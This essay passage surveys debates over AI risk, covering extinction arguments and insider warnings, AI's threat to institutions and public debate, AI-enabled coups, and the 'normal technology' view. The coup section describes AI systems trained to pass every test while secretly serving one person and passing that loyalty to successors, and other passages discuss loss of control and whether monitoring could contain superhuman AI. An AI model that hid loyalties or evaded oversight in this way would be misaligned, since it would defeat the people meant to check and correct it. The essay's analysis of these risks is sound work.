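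The risk therefore depends heavily on how fast capabilities improve. Developers will have many chances to notice trouble if going from human level to far beyond it takes twenty years, but may have hardly any if it takes Christiano's six months.

### Near-certainty and one in ten

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a 2024 Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, accepts most of this argument but is far less sure of its conclusion. Axios reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. *The Problem* quotes him as saying that 10 per cent within twenty years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and also quotes him as saying that he "actually" thinks the existential threat is above 50 per cent. Hinton has explained that his lower figure allows for the views of colleagues who worry less than he does.

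He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares partly because he is answering a different question. They predict what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence, while most percentage estimates of the risk also include the chance that nobody does. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. Their estimate would be 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent. Someone who agreed about the timing but was as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares about the result would say nearly 40 per cent.

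The remaining disagreement is about the premises. If a person gives each of the five a probability of 65 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 77 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 99 per cent each. This calculation covers only takeover, so the probability of extinction would be lower unless takeover always led to extinction. Near-certainty therefore requires very strong support for every premise, which the second and fifth in particular do not have. A figure like Hinton's requires only that someone find each premise more likely than not.

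Yudkowsky and Soares answer that listing the steps to disaster makes their conclusion look more fragile than it is. They argue that disaster will follow unless developers solve several hard problems at the first attempt, so safety depends on a long chain of successes. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is over whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps to disaster or those of the steps to safety. Russell and Bengio treat alignment as a hard research problem that a different kind of AI might solve. Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain about what people want, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect researchers to succeed in time, and want the whole world to stop trying to build superintelligence.

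### One sentence in May 2023

For years these arguments circulated mainly among specialists. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. Another group had published such a letter two months earlier, asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments.

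Hundreds of people signed the statement, including more than a hundred professors of AI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, and the security expert Bruce Schneier also signed. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully".

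The signatures made it hard to claim that only outsiders took extinction seriously. They showed much less about how likely the signatories thought extinction was, because the sentence they signed contains no probability, date or mechanism. People who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both sign it. They could also sign without putting extinction ahead of everything else. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also called bias, misinformation and cyberattacks urgent, and said that societies can manage several risks at once.

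### September 2026

Coxon, 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

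The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, but not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that a race would force it to cut corners. He warned of a danger to the species, but traced it to competition between companies and to letting them make the decision themselves.

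Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate was more than 10 per cent within a decade. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to have one, though he thought the company was trying its best.

Hubinger added that "the risk from present models is low", a remark Manx Radio quoted and many headlines left out. He was worried about AI building a smarter version of itself, which he said was happening "faster than we thought". His two judgements are consistent because the argument is about systems that do not exist yet, which also means that nobody can check his estimate by looking at today's products. The BBC noted, in a report that The Overspill (2026) reproduced, that he did not say how AI would kill everyone. His estimate was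 a judgement about premises one to five, and he did not show the reasoning behind it.

Other insiders had said similar things. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June over the same concerns, wrote that many AI researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Williamson reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 when people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning. It thought the size of the audience had changed, not the argument.

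The warnings drew two kinds of criticism. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as AI companies prepared to sell shares, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, although he still owned some in OpenAI. Forlini criticized him for offering no documents, specific incidents or proposals. She was right about the evidence, but Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* reported that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said. Insiders also see unreleased models before anyone else, but they have no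 more experience of a superintelligence than Musk has.

Christiano published his statement on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the safety committee of OpenAI's non-profit board. In his statement, he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and said the AI industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and wrote that "if that happens then most people could die".

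Both men wrote "could", but Christiano's sentence is more guarded than Hubinger's because it makes the deaths depend on loss of control and refers to "most people" rather than "all humans". Christiano put the overall risk of loss of control, not of the deaths, at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. Taken literally, these figures imply a risk of about 6 per cent a year in the second and third years if the world gets through the first. He warned against reading them so precisely, and said they only conveyed roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

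His words carried weight partly because he had earlier been optimistic. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) said he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Readers disagreed about the tone of his statement. One thought his new role had made him soften his language, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, and both could be right.

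### Why repairing institutions is not enough for them

People who hold this view rarely deny that AI could damage democracy, but they consider extinction a different class of harm because survivors can repair a political order. West Germans had a working democracy within a few years of the fall of the Nazi regime, after a war that killed tens of millions. Societies usually learn to handle a new technology through accidents, lawsuits and reforms, but Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that this method fails for existential risks because they leave no chance to learn from mistakes.

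They also think that asking who should control AI assumes that somebody can. If the second premise is right, an elected government that builds a superintelligence is in as much danger as a dictator who does, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares wrote "anyone" in their title. Spreading the technology among more owners, a natural remedy for concentrated power, could then increase the danger, because more groups could make the fatal mistake.

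The contrast is weaker for a permanent tyranny, which also allows no second attempt. The people who fear extinction also need the institutions that the other side wants to protect. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty against building superintelligence, and only functioning governments could negotiate one, inspect the data centres and punish violators.

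## The case that AI mainly endangers institutions and self-government

Other critics think AI endangers the governments that would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence. They expect people to survive AI but lose the means of governing themselves. Their arguments don't depend on superintelligence or on AI systems with goals of their own. In most of these arguments, AI does what its owner or user asks.

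These critics describe four ways AI could undermine institutions and self-government. Institutions could hand decisions to AI and lose the expertise and public trust they depend on. Citizens could lose a shared basis of fact. Rulers who no longer need people as workers or taxpayers could lose their reason to listen to them. A few people could seize power without the cooperation that coups used to need. Today's AI can already damage institutions and public debate. The arguments about rulers and coups mostly assume systems that can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers.

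### Handing decisions to AI

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), both law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations such as courts and hospitals put into practice. A court could therefore keep its judges and its building while the institution behind it decays. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that they think AI does this damage while working as intended, so misuse is not their main worry.

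They begin with expertise. When one employee takes over from another, the newcomer picks up know-how that nobody has written down and adapts it to new circumstances. If AI does the job well enough, managers have a financial reason not to hire the newcomer. The remaining staff still have to find and repair the AI's mistakes, but they get less practice when it is right, so over time fewer of them know how.

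When institutions rely on AI, their decisions become harder to challenge. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that tells someone they owe $100,000 because its new AI system found the debt, although nobody there knows exactly how. The figure might be correct, but the taxpayer can't dispute reasoning that nobody can explain, or find out whether the office would treat a neighbour the same way. People accept unwelcome rulings partly because officials have to give reasons for them, so an office that stops giving reasons loses some legitimacy even if it becomes more accurate.

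Automation also removes the people who might object. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a false alarm. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI system in his position would have defied its instructions, since it has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge a superior. They also expect AI to weaken the trust between colleagues that makes honest disagreement possible. In one survey they cite, 42 per cent of people who had received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague came to trust that colleague less.

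All this is plausible, but the paper supports it with sociological theory and individual cases, which can't show how often AI does more harm than good. One of its claims, that AI rarely produces original ideas, already looks outdated. The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that claim, because a decision nobody can explain is hard to contest whether it is brilliant or stupid. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but wants "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks the criticism applies to current methods and not to every possible kind of AI. He is right about the limit, but the new title would exclude some of the best examples, such as the algorithms used to advise judges on bail and sentencing, which are mostly older systems that predict behaviour rather than generate content.

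### Losing a shared basis of fact

Hartzog and Silbey count the press among the institutions at risk, because AI can produce nonsense far more easily than journalists can refute it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a broader argument in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI.

Harari describes democracy as a conversation. The citizens of a small city can hold it in the town square, but millions of strangers need newspapers or broadcasters, and he knows of no large-scale democracy before mass media. Democracies also need ways to find and correct mistakes, which he calls self-correcting mechanisms. These include courts, scientific journals, a free press and elections, which let voters reverse a bad choice.

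AI threatens public debate in two ways. First, social media companies already choose what each person sees with algorithms designed to hold attention. Harari's main example is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017 because outrage kept people on the site. This could happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. Second, newer systems can write the material themselves, pose as people and befriend millions of users at once. Citizens then can't tell whether an opinion is popular or who is behind it, and many may reasonably stop believing anything. If voters can't agree on what the government did, they can't hold it responsible, even if election officials count every vote honestly.

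Public bodies may also be too slow to respond. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that AI systems can shape what citizens believe before those bodies notice that a story is spreading.

People once said similar things about printing, and Harari thinks its history supports him. *The Hammer of the Witches*, a manual for witch-hunters, was an early bestseller, while Copernicus's book on the movements of the planets did not sell out its first edition of about 400 copies. Harari attributes the scientific revolution less to the printing press than to the academies and journals that checked what people printed. If he is right, citizens can recover from widespread falsehoods only with help from the institutions that Hartzog and Silbey think AI is weakening.

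Harari's argument requires AI to leave people less able to agree on facts than they were before, when partisan newspapers and talk radio had already made agreement hard. It doesn't require AI to be good at changing people's minds, which is a separate empirical question. People can also use AI to check a politician's claim or understand a bill. Harari wants governments to ban bots that pose as humans, just as they ban counterfeit money. Under such a ban, people could still consult AI systems that are open about being AI.

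### Rulers who no longer need the ruled

Reliable facts help citizens judge a ruler, but citizens also need ways to force the ruler to listen. Borretti gives three examples in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*: truck drivers can strike, police can stand back while protesters topple a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Even the most powerful people need others to work for them, and those others can refuse, but refusing would achieve nothing if AI did the work.

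The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel prize in 2024, has long studied this kind of bargaining power. In earlier work with James Robinson, he argued that Western elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. Elites could easily break a promise of reform once the unrest had passed, and extending the vote made the promise credible. Acemoglu also thinks that democracy needs to deliver prosperity to workers. MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive* describes his view that the industrial age made this possible, but that since about 1980 rising inequality and lost factory jobs have alienated many American workers from democratic institutions. *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he therefore sees Donald Trump as a symptom of an older problem.

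Acemoglu thinks AI's effect on democracy depends on whether it replaces workers or creates new tasks that make them more valuable. Fortune (2026) says he has studied this question about technology for much longer than he has studied AI. He thinks people can choose which happens, and in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (2026) he calls for "pro-worker AI". American tax law currently favours replacement. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) reports a calculation by Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson that a company buying automation equipment or software pays a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired people for the same tasks.

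Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, go much further, because they expect AI eventually to do almost every job. They argue that governments look after ordinary people because people produce taxable wealth and can help to remove a government. A state that lives on income tax gains from good schools and fair courts, which make its citizens more productive. If the money comes from AI companies instead, schools are just an expense. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have little financial reason to pay them.

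The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens and worse governments than one would expect. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and extracting it takes workers. To tell whether the curse is taking hold, they suggest comparing a government's dependence on AI companies with Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil, which supplies about 75 per cent of its revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, and citizens should worry more as their government's dependence on AI companies approaches the Saudi level.

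But some oil states have served their citizens much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, is therefore wrong to offer Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty. Still, Oman's citizens became much healthier without gaining the power to replace the sultan, and a government funded by AI might likewise pay everyone a generous income while ignoring what they want.

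Norway is a more hopeful example because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. It has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly strong democracies did not. This weakens their argument about established democracies. They reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

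*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects more simply that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this. They can't strike, and most of them pay much less income tax than when they worked, but politicians court them because they turn out to vote. But their votes count only as long as the people with weapons respect the result.

### An order that nobody can refuse

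In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how that last safeguard could fail. Nobody has ever taken over a country alone, because plotters need soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. Davidson and his colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. These systems would be far more capable than the office software that worries Hartzog and Silbey, but would still follow a person's instructions.

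The report describes three routes, which plotters could combine. In the most visible one, a leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that put his orders above the law, and each replacement might look like an efficiency measure. In the second, an executive at an AI company, or a spy inside one, could train a system to pass every test while secretly serving one person. Governments might then install it throughout the army and civil service, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them. In the third, a few people in a company or government could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert strategists and hackers, while the courts and legislators trying to stop them would have nothing comparable. The gap could be especially wide if AI had begun to automate AI research.

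South Korea's failed martial law shows how much a refusal to obey orders can matter. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he had not obeyed. Yoon disputed this account. Within hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave way.

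If armed drones and robots had surrounded the building instead, and their developers had trained them to obey the president above the constitution, no general could have stalled and no young soldier could have hesitated at the door. If the machines had been secretly loyal to someone outside the government, that person could have given the order, and even the president might not have known who was in control. If the plotters also had exclusive access to the best hacking systems, they could have cut off the lawmakers' phones before most of them heard the news, and the vote might never have taken place.

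Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the plot needs only two officers, the chance is 0.9², or 81 per cent. Real officers watch what the others do, so both obedience and refusal can spread quickly, but a plot that depends on fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

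AI systems could also make coups harder. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that AI would challenge an order, but developers can train systems to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend. A system trained this way might refuse more dependably than a frightened conscript. Their report also recommends checking systems independently for hidden loyalties and giving several bodies access to the strongest ones. These remedies would work only if outsiders could verify the training, which is difficult because nobody can read a system's goals directly.

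The fear of coups differs most from the fear of extinction over AI that obeys its user. Perfect obedience would ease Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about misalignment, but it would also make an AI system ideal for helping its user seize power. No army today could replace most of its soldiers with machines, so a coup carried out entirely by robots is some way off. One that used some robots alongside soldiers might come sooner, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. AI could also help an elected leader dismantle checks on his power from within, though he would need loyal officials more than robots.

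### The typewriter objection

People have often feared that new machines and media would ruin society, but institutions have usually adapted. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that, from the printing press to the internet, some new tools strengthened democratic life while others made it easier to manipulate people and concentrate power. In a Jotwell review of Hartzog and Silbey's paper, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz considers the objection that AI is no more dangerous to journalism than the change from typewriters to computers was. He accepts that institutions can benefit from new technology, but notes that the typesetters might disagree, since their strike against automation failed to stop it and helped to close four newspapers.

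Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts and universities as they ought to be, not as they are. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* introduces his reply. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between an AI system and no help. This is a serious problem for Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI will probably destroy institutions. If a court already takes years to hear a case and gives the loser a page of boilerplate, AI might make it more legitimate. Horwitz adds that trust in institutions was falling long before chatbots, and thinks AI may be an "accelerant" of that decline.

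Those who fear AI reply that earlier machines still needed people. Drago and Laine point out that a company could buy its analysts laptops but could not give a laptop an analyst's job. Similarly, printing presses needed people to write the newspaper, and tanks needed people to drive them to parliament.

They also deny that technology has always spread power more widely. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons allowed a small elite in chariots to dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and economic inequality fell. On this account, democracy has flourished partly because industrial states needed educated workers and mass armies, and that need could end. Harari argues separately that adaptation can involve terrible suffering. Industrial societies went through imperial conquest, totalitarian rule and two world wars while learning to live with their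 machines.

Past technologies are therefore good evidence that courts and newspapers can survive new tools, but much weaker evidence about what happens when rulers no longer need people, because no earlier technology made that possible.

### What could be undone

Horwitz thinks that Perlman wants an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits, and that Hartzog and Silbey's warning makes more sense as a call for precaution against irreversible harm. But much of the harm they describe can be reversed. They cite an automated system that wrongly accused about 30,000 Dutch parents of benefit fraud. Journalists and members of parliament exposed the affair, the government resigned over it in January 2021, and the state began to compensate the victims. Lost expertise takes longer to restore. An agency that has trained no inspectors for twenty years can switch off its AI system quickly, but it will have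 nobody to take over the work.

Public debate can recover too, through laws such as Harari's proposed ban on fake people, but legislators first have to agree that there is a problem. Damage to both institutions and shared facts is therefore more serious than damage to either alone. The Dutch parents got justice because newspapers could establish what had happened and parliament could act on it.

Lost bargaining power is harder to recover, because people need some power to get it back. *Position* therefore proposes that governments pass a tax on AI while they still have a reason to care about citizens. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses giving people economic leverage similar to workers' ability to withhold their labour. Either measure is far easier to win while voters still matter to the people in charge, since voters without leverage could only ask for it as a favour.

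A successful AI-enabled coup is the most likely of these disasters to last. Dictatorships have ended through popular revolts, splits among the ruler's supporters, defeat by foreign powers and the ruler's death. A ruler with AI police and soldiers would have much less to fear from crowds or mutinous generals. Drago and Laine expect such a state to detect almost every serious threat to its power. Foreign governments might still bring it down, unless they had fallen to similar coups or the ruler had far better weapons. The ruler would eventually die, but he could instruct the machines to keep enforcing his laws.

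## The case that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. By contrast, people who fear extinction and people who fear an AI-backed dictatorship tend to agree that AI will develop faster than societies can adapt to it. Two weeks before the essay appeared, a Californian research group called the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at virtually every task within two years, according to the summary in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). In the scenario's darker ending, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

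The word "normal" in the title of *AI as Normal Technology* misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate title. They expect AI to have profound and unpredictable effects, and deny only that it needs a theory of its own. They also don't predict that AI research will stall. They think the effects will be gradual however fast the models improve, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their position.

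### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's World Bank conference talk, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps | Capable models are often unreliable |
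| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

An AI model can pass the bar exam, but legal work is different from answering exam questions, so somebody still has to turn the model into a product that lawyers can rely on. Lawyers then need time to learn what it does well. Adapting to the product is harder still, because many people have to change what they do at once. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they reorganised their factories around it. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

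AI also spreads more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a practice game hurts nobody. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar cycle of practice and improvement but needed more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as crime, insurance and child protection. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One newer hospital tool for spotting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

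Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that chatbots reached people quickly, but think this is a poor measure of how much people use them. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. These figures are old, but it is still useful to distinguish having a tool from depending on it. Narayanan's favourite warning against hasty predictions is Geoffrey Hinton's statement in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

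### Control without superintelligence

In a separate argument about safety, Narayanan and Kapoor say the right way to compare people and machines is by their power, meaning their ability to change their surroundings, rather than by their intelligence. Humans became powerful by mastering tools, and AI is another tool they can master. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore compare an AI system with trained people who have AI of their own.

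On this view, AI will rarely beat people as thoroughly as it does at chess, where computation is decisive. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, and gaps in existing knowledge limit medical research. Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable predictions that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

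They also expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and limit its access to what the job requires. A company would try it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that took commands far too literally would fail early. The guide says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan predicts that most human work will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

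The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* raises a problem with this view. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such a system seems unlikely to fall far short of human-level general intelligence, and it is unclear how much control the executives would have. Someone who approves whatever the AI recommends, and has lost the expertise to judge it, has formal authority but no real control.

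Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "(by far) the most speculative" of the risks they discuss. They are more concerned about problems that earlier technologies also caused under capitalism, particularly inequality. The large systemic risks they list include entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power, a weaker free press, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian governments. Their view is closer to Hartzog and Silbey's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's, although they are more confident than the two law professors that institutions can adapt.

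### The AI Futures Project's six objections

Within months, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rival scenario, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, beginning with the claim that adoption is slow. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cited surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group thinks the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such surveys lump trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

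Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing in that exchange, but the AI Futures Project has a stronger point. Its scenario requires rapid change in AI companies, governments and armed forces, not in hospitals or law firms. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay.

The group disputes the claim that the world limits how fast learning can happen, observing that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and that could improve. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may not be starting from scratch, since evolution could have given them most of the necessary reflexes. On self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. The group agrees that there will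 be no sudden jump, but replies that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

The third thesis is that superintelligence is either meaningless or impossible. In response, the group recommends a spoof paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has no single definition, even though a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Professional pundits once seemed to be the best forecasters, until researchers found amateurs who beat them, and then found ways of combining forecasts that beat the amateurs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their own point, because better tools raise human performance. That reply holds only as long as a person with an AI system does better than the system would alone.

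The AI Futures Project accepts that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to the human level, because they provide more time, but doubts that they would work against something much smarter. A good password keeps out a spammer but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, so spy agencies work hard to ensure their own agents are loyal. This objection depends on the previous one, because ordinary security might be enough if AI never gets far beyond the best humans.

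Narayanan and Kapoor would give less weight to "speculative" risks, meaning risks that further research might show to be zero. An asteroid that may hit the Earth is speculative in this sense, because better measurements will show whether it will hit, but nuclear war is not. The group replies that forecasters can't agree on nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. No one has a precise model of how AI will affect social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about that. This is the most damaging of the six objections, because Narayanan and Kapoor apply a stricter standard of evidence to extinction than to the harms on their own list.

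Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what comes after the world they describe. They compare doing so to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project guesses that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, and replies that people today wish earlier generations had acted on climate change and antibiotic resistance. That is a good reason to begin research early, but it doesn't help anyone choose precautions that will still make sense in fifty years.

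In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the reply mostly did not address their argument. The AI Futures Project thinks everything depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters much less, because a better-designed AI would still face obstacles outside the system. If an AI invented a drug overnight, the drug would still have to go through a clinical trial. The AI Futures Project answers that a superintelligence could also persuade officials to cut red tape, but this assumes the power over people that Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would have.

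### Pinker and Alexander on the nature of intelligence

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from the study of the mind. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Since goals and environments differ, he thinks there are as many intelligences as combinations of the two, and he expects "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

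Steven Pinker doesn't think IQ scores show how to build a superintelligence. They measure differences among humans. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker likened them to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but that doesn't show how to build a superathlete.

Pinker also argued that an AI that thought like Einstein but a thousand times faster, which Aaronson had imagined, would still have to wait for particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials. In his words, "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". Aaronson agreed that it would have to wait, but thought that thousands of such AIs working together would still leave human scientists with little to do except understand and carry out their ideas.

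The argument resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which a machine turns people's bodies into paperclips. He also repeated that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

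Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered on 6 October that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and he sees no reason why progress should stop just short of human intelligence. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 critics mocked AI for failing to count three trophies on a table, and that Pinker had doubted larger models would stop making such mistakes. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without training specifically for those skills.

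Alexander is right about the record. Pinker also wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show that it could, and lawyers were using its successors within two years. The fact that so many skills have improved together is hard to reconcile with a future of separate gadgets. Pinker's point about experiment has held up much better, since no model can finish a five-year drug trial in a week. But it limits how fast AI can discover new science more than it limits the damage AI could do with existing science, such as by hacking a power grid.

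Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker thinks AI poses real dangers. His 2022 list included mass unemployment, systems that sort people unfairly and systems that deceive them, and he expected each to need its own remedy. These are dangers to society, and most appear in some form on Narayanan and Kapoor's list too.

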